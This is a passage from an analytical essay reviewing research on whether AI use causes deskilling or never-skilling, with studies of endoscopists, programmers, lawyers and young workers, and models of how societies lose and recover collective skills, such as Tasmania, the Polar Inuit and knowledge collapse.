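Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a Nature news report from June 2026, reviewed the early evidence on how AI affects skills and called it "not good". It mentions a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians worried about losing skills, but that can't show whether anyone has actually lost them.

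In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years. In late 2021 the clinics installed an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. They used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

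They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors found one in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The drop of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

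The doctors may nonetheless have been seeing different patients. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the spare capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that a heavier workload might have tired the doctors or left them less time. The researchers had no record of how long each examination took.

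The results with AI also raise doubts, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those examinations, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but pooled results from 20 randomised trials had suggested that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors' own contribution had fallen by more than the AI added, or something else about the examinations had changed.

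*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that two other measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. This is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per examination did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, and in a study of this size a real change could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The other measure, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

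The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. A clinic that has had an unusually good three months will tend to look worse in the next three, even if its doctors work no differently. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the pattern.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They performed 648 examinations without AI in the second period, more than 80 per cent as many as in the first. Even people who give up a task completely usually take months to lose their skill, so it would be surprising if doctors this experienced had forgotten how to find adenomas in three months while still looking for them without help about half the time. It seems more likely that they had begun to look less carefully, or in a different way, because they were used to the AI pointing things out.

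In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a version of this, which they called skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. The letter recommended scheduling work with the AI turned off so that doctors keep their ability to detect polyps unaided. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials. Patients are worse off on the day of the examination whichever explanation is right, but a doctor who has changed habits could presumably change them back much faster than one who has to relearn the skill.

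### Learning a library with an assistant

Scientific American's second example is an experiment on programmers, which the article presents as a test of whether they are losing skills. But none of the participants had used the software before, so the experiment tested never-skilling, which is failing to learn a skill in the first place.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two small tasks using Trio, a code library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half of them could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete answers to both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They all then took a quiz, without AI, that tested how well they understood the library's main ideas and whether they could read code that used it and find errors in it.

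The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which was probably how they learned.

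The researchers also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI group by how people had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
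| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The two people who scored 86 per cent and the four who scored 39 per cent all let the assistant write their code, but the two higher scorers then asked it to explain what it had written. Those who relied on it to fix their errors were the slowest and learned the least. These groups are tiny. The experiment randomly assigned people to its two halves, but they chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway.

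The quiz came straight after the tasks, which took about half an hour, so the experiment can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a week of real work with the library. The participants also had little reason to learn Trio, since they received a flat fee and were told to hurry. Shen and Tamkin had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and record people's screens.

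### Other studies from 2026

Larger experiments have found similar effects on simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) describes randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People given AI did better while they had it, but once they had to work alone, they did worse than the comparison group and were more likely to give up. Liu thinks AI leads people to expect immediate answers. If so, part of the drop in performance comes from people trying less hard, and might disappear once they get used to working alone again.

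*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This gap could exaggerate the harm, because people who ask for help may be weaker at puzzles to begin with. People's scores with AI also overestimated how well they would do without it, by an average of 0.22 puzzles a minute, so a manager who sees only AI-assisted work could miss a shortfall in skill.

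These experiments were short, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for indirect signs of it in users' practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT came out, ordinary users who showed these signs more strongly improved a little less. A difference of one standard deviation in these signs went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, roughly 6 per cent of the average gain.

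Among people who had qualified for major contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person, however, signs of AI use were not associated with significantly slower improvement. Among those who had started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a larger shift toward practice with these signs was associated with somewhat better team scores. Yao's explanation is that the contests select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Solving problems at the first attempt might also mean that someone has improved or is choosing easier problems, and the change in practice habits did not clearly coincide with the release of the AI tools. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so some users may have used AI to get their ratings.

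The best evidence against a general loss of skill is a trial with patent lawyers by David Autor and colleagues. According to the newsletter The Signal, the trial randomised access to AI among 133 lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. In a final test without AI, the lawyers who had been using it outperformed the control group by 0.32 standard deviations. Yao adds that only the senior lawyers did better than their counterparts. The junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly, which Autor and colleagues take to mean that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* notes that the AI group was twice the size of the control group, partly to help Google acquire users for its product. That commercial aim is a reason for some caution, but random assignment makes the trial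 better evidence on experienced professionals than the colonoscopy study.

Some students have learned more with AI too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who used AI to study an unfamiliar topic did better on knowledge tests, even a week later. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a similar benefit for law students who had used AI early in a project.

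These results don't necessarily contradict Shen and Tamkin's. People can learn from an assistant that explains a topic, but one that completes the exercise removes their reason to do it. Experience probably matters too, because a senior lawyer can compare an AI draft with hundreds of earlier ones and notice what is different, while a junior lawyer may not know what to look for. On present evidence, AI seems more likely to stop beginners from learning a skill than to make experts lose one within a few months. No trial has tested experts after several years.

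### Has anyone watched a skill return?

People can do badly just after losing access to AI without having suffered a lasting loss. To measure the lasting loss, researchers would need to compare people's performance before they used AI with their performance after some months of ordinary work without it. In the Polish clinics, the rate was 28.4 per cent before the doctors used AI and 22.4 per cent when they were first tested without it. If the clinics had then switched the AI off for good and the rate had returned to 28.4 per cent, there would have been no lasting loss. If it had recovered only to 25.4 per cent, half the fall would have persisted. But nobody measured the rate after months without AI, and even the 22.4 per cent figure comes from a time when the doctors were still using AI on other days.

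There is no *A* in never-skilling, so researchers would have to compare people who learned with AI with people who learned without it, give both groups the same amount of unaided practice, and see whether the gap closed.

| Study | Did people have the skill before? | Time with the machine | Last test without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | Yes | Years | One day in a simulator, with automation still in normal use at work |
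| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | At least some did | More than a decade | No formal test, but the staff had to work without the software |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | About 3 months | During the same 3 months |
| Shen and Tamkin | No | Up to 35 minutes | Straight afterwards |
| Patent-lawyer trial | Seniors yes, juniors partly | 3 months | At the end of the 3 months |
| Contractor and Reyes | No | One session | One week later |
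| Yao | Varied | Up to about 3 years after ChatGPT | Contests without AI, with AI still available for practice |

None of these researchers took AI away and then tested the same people repeatedly while they practised without it, so there is no measurement of how long people take to regain a skill they lost to AI. The closest case is the accounting firm that had to carry on without its software, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues discuss ways to recover the lost skills as well as the loss itself. But a case study of one firm can't show how quickly individual accountants relearned the work, or how that depended on whether they had done it before.

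In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that organisations wrongly expect human ability to return by itself when they withdraw an AI system. They may find that they lack skilled staff, that the tacit knowledge has gone, and that people no longer trust their own judgement. The warning is reasonable, since people have to practise to regain a skill and somebody has to arrange that practice. But Frimpong relies largely on earlier automation research, including the accounting case. One of Frimpong's own examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned, and Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account shows how it affected the recruiters' judgement afterwards.

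In older research on relearning, people who had typed or juggled years earlier recovered the skill in a fraction of the time it first took them to learn it. An endoscopist with 28 years of experience would probably also recover quickly. The programmers who delegated their Trio tasks would have no earlier skill with Trio to recover, but they missed only half an hour of learning. A junior lawyer who had delegated drafting for five years would have much more to learn.

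### When an agent does the whole task

Most of these studies tested tools that did only part of the work. The colonoscopy system highlighted polyps, but the doctor still guided the instrument, decided what each growth was and removed it. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the person may only give instructions at the start and check the result.

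Shen and Tamkin's experiment used GPT-4o, but it is less out of date than that suggests. The assistant could already write the whole solution, so a stronger model would not have given the programmers much more opportunity to avoid the work. Most of them didn't take full advantage of that opportunity, which limited the harm. Of the 25 whose recordings the researchers could analyse, 21 asked for an explanation at some point and only 16 asked for any code. Some spent several minutes rereading the task to work out what to ask. An agent doesn't require this effort, so Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents than with a chat assistant, although the experiment did not test this.

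Supervising an agent might maintain some skills. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on whether people follow what the machine is doing. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they can, because an agent produces plans, tool calls and code faster than a person can read them, and asks for permission so often that users start approving requests without much thought. They cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These are sensible ways to save time, but they skip much of the reasoning that the developers would have practised by writing the code.

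The trials of assistants may therefore underestimate what agents do to skill. It is hard to say by how much, because people who hand over one task may take on harder ones and learn from those instead. The 1971 pilots, who stopped flying completely, may be a better guide to what happens to unused skills than the Polish doctors, who still worked without AI about half the time. Those pilots had only recently trained, and experts might retain more. But in four months the pilots lost the ability to remember procedures, keep track of a situation and notice when something was wrong, and programmers, lawyers and accountants depend on these abilities for most of their work.

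## Is there a point after which a society's lost skills do not come back?

The pilots in the 1971 experiment could presumably have relearned what they forgot, because their instructors were still flying. A society can relearn a skill this way only while someone who has it can still teach it. If a trade stops training newcomers, the skill will disappear when the last member retires, even if all the members stay in excellent practice.

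### When nobody follows the people who retire

Suppose a country has 300 specialists in some trade, spread evenly between the ages of 35 and 65, so that ten retire each year. A newcomer needs ten years beside a working specialist to learn the job. If the trade stops recruiting today and dismisses its trainees, half of the specialists will have retired in 15 years and all of them in 30.

The deadline for changing course is year 20, because a full apprenticeship takes ten years and the youngest specialist retires in year 30. A hundred specialists are still working in year 20, so the trade may not look endangered.

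| Years since recruitment stopped | Specialists still working | Of these, how many will work ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 200 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 15 | 150 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

Recovery can be slow even if the trade restarts training before the deadline. If it begins recruiting again in year 15, only 50 of the old specialists will remain when the first trainees qualify in year 25. If each specialist can teach only one person at a time, the trade will then have about 100 members and will not get back to 300 until about year 55, 40 years after recruiting resumed. If each could teach five people at once, recovery would take ten years.

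The example leaves out that real trades can bring retired people back to teach and bring in specialists from abroad. But it also optimistically assumes that the trade still has its plant and customers after 20 years without recruits.

It also assumes that recruitment stops completely. If recruitment fell by a fifth and stayed at that level, the trade would shrink by a fifth over 30 years and then hold steady. The skill would keep declining after that only if a smaller trade were worse at preserving its knowledge.

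### Henrich's model of Tasmania

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich (2004) proposed a reason why there might be a point after which a society's lost skills do not come back. People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when it was still joined to Australia. Rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

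Archaeologists have found signs that the Tasmanians once had skills they later lost. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians had probably used some of them to make warm clothing, which they also seem to have lost. Fish bones disappear at about the same time, although one archaeologist thinks the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished.

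In Henrich's model, everybody who wants to learn a skill tries to copy the most skilled person they know of. Most of them end up worse than the person they copied, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next learners copy the best of those. The average level of skill changes as follows:

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*).

Here *z* is the group's average skill, Δ*z* is its change from one round of learning to the next, *N* is the number of learners, and ln is the natural logarithm. The typical learner falls short of the model by *α*, which is large for skills that are hard to copy. *β* measures how widely results vary between learners. *ε* is a mathematical constant, about 0.577, that appears because Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

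A larger group tends to have a better best performer. Under Henrich's assumptions, the best of *N* people exceeds the average by *β* ln *N*. The group improves if this lead is larger than what learners lose in copying, and gets a little worse each generation if it is smaller.

Skill holds steady when Δ*z* is zero, so the smallest pool that can hold a skill is

*N*\* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − *ε*).

The ratio *α*/*β* measures a skill's difficulty. A skill with a ratio of 7 needs a pool of about 620 people, one with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,670, and one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. Each extra point multiplies the required pool by about 2.7, so a modest increase in difficulty puts a skill beyond a small group's reach.

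Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He put *N* at about 800 after allowing for the division of work between men and women and leaving out children and older people. A pool of that size could maintain skills with a ratio up to about 7.3. Once cut off from the mainland, the Tasmanians would therefore have lost their hardest skills but kept the easier ones. This fits the record of their stone tools, which became somewhat finer during the same period.

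Nothing in the equation makes a loss permanent. If *N* rises again, Δ*z* becomes positive and skill starts to grow. But the group has to rediscover the improvements one by one, unless it can copy somebody who still has them. Bone tools took more than 4,000 years to disappear, so their loss is a poor guide to how fast an industry might lose a skill.

The fishing story, if it is true, adds another obstacle to recovering a lost skill, because people may stop wanting what it produced. Early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were amazed at how many fish the visitors caught, but were disgusted at the thought of eating them and kept refusing offers of fish. In Ritchie's terms, they had lost the intent to fish as well as the capacity, and nobody took up fishing again in nearly 4,000 years.

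### Does population size really matter?

Some archaeologists argue that Tasmanians gave up fishing and sewn clothing by choice, rather than losing the skills, because neither was worth the trouble in a cold, wet climate where seals were plentiful and grease kept out the weather. Henrich replies that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but harsher climate and had barbed spears, nets, sewn capes and bone-tipped arrows, which took 14 steps and seven tools to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

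In 2006 the anthropologist Dwight Read replied to Henrich that the Tasmanians' tools may have been quite adequate for how they lived. He later compared hunter-gatherer societies and found that the complexity of their tools depended on how risky their food supply was and how often they moved camp, and that population size did not predict it. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that Henrich's result holds only under implausible conditions, such as everyone being able to find and copy the best performer, and that it conflicts with much of the archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

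The objection about copying is strong, because many people learn crafts from their parents, who are rarely the best in the group. Henrich concluded that this would slow the change without moving the threshold. But his conclusion requires children to lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that other learners do lose some.

Some evidence supports Henrich. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific island societies with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones, though they compared only ten societies.

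Researchers have also tested the idea in laboratories. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then learn from others in their group. Larger groups were less likely to let the designs deteriorate, improved them more often, and were more likely to keep both. But in a 2019 experiment with paper aeroplanes by Nicolas Fay and colleagues, the planes improved over the generations when people could study one predecessor's plane, but not when they could study two or four, possibly because they had too much to take in. Both experiments were too short to test a skill that takes years to learn.

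Isolation and small numbers probably do make complicated skills more fragile, but nobody knows how small a group is too small. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would measure *α* and *β* by experiment, and without such measurements a figure like 620 only illustrates the model. Modern specialties have survived with fewer people. The United States kept up nuclear weapons design with well under a hundred good designers, because long supervised training, written records and nuclear tests reduced what each newcomer lost in learning. When a trade cuts both its training and its number of practitioners, *α* rises and *N* falls.

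### How the Polar Inuit got their kayaks back

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a rare example of a society that lost important skills and recovered them. Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich describe the case in *The cultural niche* (2011). In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the group's oldest and most knowledgeable members. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, or the spears they used for fishing. Without these they could not hunt caribou or catch the local fish, and their numbers fell over the following decades.

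In about 1862, Inuit migrants from around Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, came across the Polar Inuit. The migrants still had the skills that the Polar Inuit had lost, and the Polar Inuit learned them quickly. For decades afterwards, Polar Inuit kayaks resembled the broad ones of Baffin Island rather than the slim ones of western Greenland, which suggests that the Polar Inuit copied the migrants' design instead of reconstructing their own.

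The Polar Inuit had good reason to want kayaks during those forty years, and some of them must have remembered seeing one, but apparently that was not enough to build one. This account is uncertain because much of it comes from oral histories that outsiders wrote down decades later, and colder weather with more sea ice may have made kayaks less useful for a time. Still, the speed of the recovery is hard to explain unless the group mainly lacked people who could show them how to build kayaks.

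Electric Boat helped Barrow recover in much the same way. Both recoveries depended on another group that had kept the skill. Even a skill that has died out completely in one place is much easier to restore if it survives elsewhere. If every country gave the same work to AI at about the same time, there might be no group left that had kept the skill.

### A tipping point in collective knowledge

Henrich assumes that learners always want the skill. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model an economy in which AI takes away people's reason to learn. A good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. People acquire both through the same effort, but they make that effort mainly to deal with their own case. For example, a programmer tracks down a rare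 bug to get a system working again. Explaining the bug on a public forum helps many others but benefits the programmer very little.

"Agentic" AI in this model gives people advice about their own case. The better the advice, the less they gain by studying the problem themselves, so it makes sense for each person to study less. But their studying also keeps general knowledge up to date, so as they study less, the community gradually knows less. The advice then becomes less useful too, because people need general knowledge to use it.

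In slightly simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge changes according to

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *gE*) + *s*.

*X* is how precisely the community understands the world now, and *X*′ is how precisely it will in the next period. *E* is everyone's learning effort, *g* is how much each unit of effort adds to general knowledge, and *s* is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date.

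Suppose *s* is 0.1. To keep *X* at 1, people have to add about 0.11 in each period. To keep it at 0.5, they have to add only about 0.026, roughly a quarter as much. A small stock therefore needs less added to maintain it, but people also put in less effort when the stock is small, because understanding their own case is worth less to them. Whether knowledge recovers or vanishes depends on which falls faster as the stock shrinks, the amount people need to add or the effort they put in.

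The threshold comes from how strongly effort responds to the reward for learning. When *X* is already small and halves again, the reward falls by about 29 per cent, and the effort needed to maintain the stock of knowledge falls to about a quarter. How much people cut their effort depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which it falls when the reward drops by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 4, effort also falls to about a quarter, matching what is needed. With an elasticity of 2, it falls only by half, which is more than enough to maintain the stock, so knowledge grows back. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, and the stock shrinks towards nothing.

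If the elasticity is below 4, better AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but there is no tipping point. If it is above 4, a community that starts above a tipping point settles at a high level of knowledge, while one that starts below it slides towards zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the high level can no longer be sustained and every community ends up at zero. At that boundary, a tiny improvement in AI is enough to make a stock of knowledge that had looked stable fall towards zero.

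Acemoglu and colleagues propose a policy in two phases. The government would first suspend agentic advice completely, so that people had to learn for themselves again, until the stock of general knowledge was safely above the tipping point. It would then allow the advice back but permanently limit its accuracy by adding noise. The first phase works only if the stock is still above the tipping point that exists without AI. Of all the thresholds in this literature, this one comes closest to a point of no return, because below it even a complete ban would fail. People would have too little general knowledge to make learning worthwhile.

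The limit on accuracy would be hard to set. In the model, the best level of accuracy for a very large community is more than 80 per cent of the level that causes complete collapse. A regulator who overestimated the best level by 25 per cent would therefore cause that collapse. Better pooling of knowledge, through forums or professional networks, widens the safe range, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the community's size.

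### What would remove the tipping point

The trap depends on how strongly people's learning responds to its reward, and nobody has measured this elasticity. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, calls it pivotal. A figure above 4 is high, because people would then cut their learning by more than a third if its reward fell by a tenth. Rules can lower the elasticity, as when a medical school requires students to learn anatomy whether or not they expect to need it. The MIT Stone Center, which published the model, says that in professions with compulsory training, AI would erode collective knowledge without eliminating it.

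The basic model also assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. This is already wrong in mathematics, where AI systems prove new theorems that a computer can check. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add discoveries, general knowledge could no longer settle at zero, although it could still settle at a low level. In another version, AI also helped to pool what people knew, and if it did this well enough, knowledge need not decline in the long run.

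These additions preserve knowledge, but not necessarily human skill. If AI both makes the discoveries and applies them, society could have a large stock of knowledge that hardly anyone can use without help. In the version with AI discoveries, better AI still reduces human effort, and that effort is what matters to anyone worried about whether people could take the work back.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and that the generations do not overlap. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know, and people differ in how much they care about learning. This objection seems right. If even a few people go on learning regardless of the reward, effort never falls to zero, and general knowledge never falls below some minimum. But that minimum might be low. Enthusiasts have kept many old crafts alive, but few can afford to run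 a chip factory.

The critique of the model cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but only as partial evidence. That is fair, because people now ask AI many questions that others have already answered, and repeating those questions adds little to what the community knows. The decline supports the claim that AI replaces one kind of contribution, but it can't show that effort is elastic enough to cause a collapse. The critique also calls the proposed limit on accuracy politically infeasible, and it is hard to imagine a government ordering companies to make medical advice less accurate.

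### Fewer apprentices for the best experts

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models tacit knowledge more directly. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and acquire exactly that expert's level of skill by doing them. Only the better experts employ novices, and each employs several, so the best methods spread from one generation to the next.

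If a project has *N* routine tasks and machines can do *I* of them, each expert employs *N* − *I* novices. In the long run, output grows from one period to the next by a factor of

(*N* − *I*)^*θ*,

where *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest.

In Ide's illustration, *N* is 2.7, *I* is 1 and *θ* is 0.5, so output grows by about 30 per cent each period. Then machines learn to do another half-unit of tasks. Output immediately jumps by 68 per cent, because machines do these tasks better and the novices they displace go to work for other experts. But growth drops to about 10 per cent per period, because those novices now learn from worse teachers. After three periods, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines. Employment figures would not have revealed the problem, because everyone had a job throughout.

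Growth stops if each active expert trains one novice or fewer. Experts who train exactly one novice only replace themselves, so good methods cannot spread, and if they train fewer than one, some novices have no expert to learn from. Similarly, in the retirement example, the speed of recovery depended on how many people each specialist could teach.

Ide's threshold depends on the assumptions that people acquire most of their skill at work and that novices can offer only their labour in exchange for training. If novices could borrow against their future earnings, they could pay the best experts to keep teaching them. The threshold also moves if automation saves experts enough time that they take on more projects and more novices, or if new technology creates work for beginners. Automating chores that teach nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like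 displacement than any of these, but acknowledges that nobody has tracked which experts the displaced beginners end up working for.

### Are employers taking on fewer beginners?

A firm could let its training decline without noticing. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how managers see plausible AI output, conclude that AI has replaced the skill needed to produce it, and hold back on hiring. Experienced staff keep the firm running for years, so it seems to have lost nothing. The paper offers no new data on whether this is happening, but labour economists have been looking for signs of it.

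The best-known evidence comes from payroll records from the American company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other jobs, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The falls were concentrated in jobs where AI automates the work instead of assisting with it, and they remained when the researchers left out technology companies.

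*The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites an August 2026 update in which young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 19 per cent relative to the least exposed between November 2022 and June 2026. The relative fall was 15 per cent in data to July 2025. Employment fell by 11 per cent in the most exposed jobs and rose by 10 per cent in the least exposed, so about half of the gap reflects growth in the least exposed jobs. The paper also cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that American entry-level vacancies fell by 7.5 per cent over the year to May 2026. People with more than ten years' experience made up 30 per cent of applicants for such jobs, and an employer who hires one of them gets the work done without training anyone new.

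Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in two public sources, one of which runs to September 2026. They found relative falls of about 16 and 12 per cent among the youngest workers, although the smaller fall nearly vanished when they weighted every combination of occupation, state and month equally. When they applied the same method to earlier downturns, they found falls that generative AI cannot have caused, of about 15 per cent during and after the 2001 recession and 18 per cent during and after the 2008–09 recession.

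This is a serious problem for anyone who attributes the recent fall to AI. However, in the earlier episodes older workers in the exposed jobs lost employment too, whereas recently their employment seems to have held steady or risen slightly. Meng and Chen conclude that young people probably have less access to these jobs, but that the data can't show why. The cause matters for the future of these skills. Employers start recruiting again after a recession, and a trade that stops recruiting for three years out of 30 ends up with one small age group but little other damage. If AI is the cause, recruitment may keep falling.

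Unemployment figures show less sign of trouble. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August 2026, when a new class of American graduates was looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted people who wanted a job but were not actively looking. This doesn't contradict the payroll data, since a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer may have found a different job, where they are not learning to program.

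Studies of individual firms and other countries have also had conflicting results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially of juniors. Ide cites an American study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to firms that did not. But Meng and Chen cite Danish research that found no such decline among young workers whose employers had adopted AI, and a study in which firms using the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

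Even by the largest of these estimates, trades are recruiting fewer people but have not stopped. A permanent 19 per cent cut in recruitment would eventually leave a trade 19 per cent smaller, which in Henrich's model would endanger only skills that the trade could barely maintain already. But averages over whole occupations can hide specialities that have stopped recruiting altogether. A payroll database can show a fall in the number of young programmers, but not that the dozen people who understand an old railway signalling system have had no trainee for ten years.

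## Can documents restore a lost capability?

When the last people who understand an old railway signalling system retire, they will probably leave manuals behind. The Polar Inuit had no such documents, so their forty years without kayaks can't show whether a good set of plans would have been enough to bring them back. There are general reasons to doubt it, and in a few cases people have tried to recover a technique from written sources and old objects.

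### Why instructions run out

The instruction to knead dough until it is smooth helps only a cook who can recognise smooth dough. A recipe writer could describe how smooth dough looks and feels, but the cook would still have to judge whether the dough in the bowl fits the description. However much detail the writer adds, the cook needs some skill to apply it. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly argued that a rule cannot determine how people should apply it.

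How much a document can help people restore a lost capability depends on what they can already do. No document could teach a skill to somebody with no related skill, but hardly anyone who tries to restart an industry starts with none. A baker who reads an unfamiliar recipe already knows how dough should feel, and may need only the quantities and the oven temperature.

A more damaging objection is that makers often don't know which details matter. Longer documents don't solve this, because the makers would add the wrong details. The people who produced Fogbank in the 1980s could have written ten times as much about it without mentioning the impurity it depended on.

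*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on when they visit each other's laboratories. Although the list was made to describe visits, it also suggests how much knowledge better records might save.

| Kind of knowledge | Why it is missing from the record | Could a better record preserve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps a trick secret, or the journal has no room for it | Yes |
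| Mismatched salience | Expert and learner attend to different details, so nobody mentions the one that matters | Often, if an outsider questions the expert |
| Ostensive | The expert can point to it but cannot describe it | Partly, with film, samples or measurements |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something right without knowing that it matters | Only by luck, until science explains it |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their own language grammatically | No |

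Collins thought that even photographs could not convey ostensive knowledge. That may be too pessimistic now that anyone can film an expert at work. As scientists understand a process better, they can also write down things that earlier practitioners did without noticing.

### Silk thread and pork fat

Collins drew up the list while studying a measurement that physicists in the West could not repeat. If someone strikes a crystal, it rings like a bell, and its quality factor, or *Q*, measures how long the ringing lasts:

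*Q* = π*fτ*.

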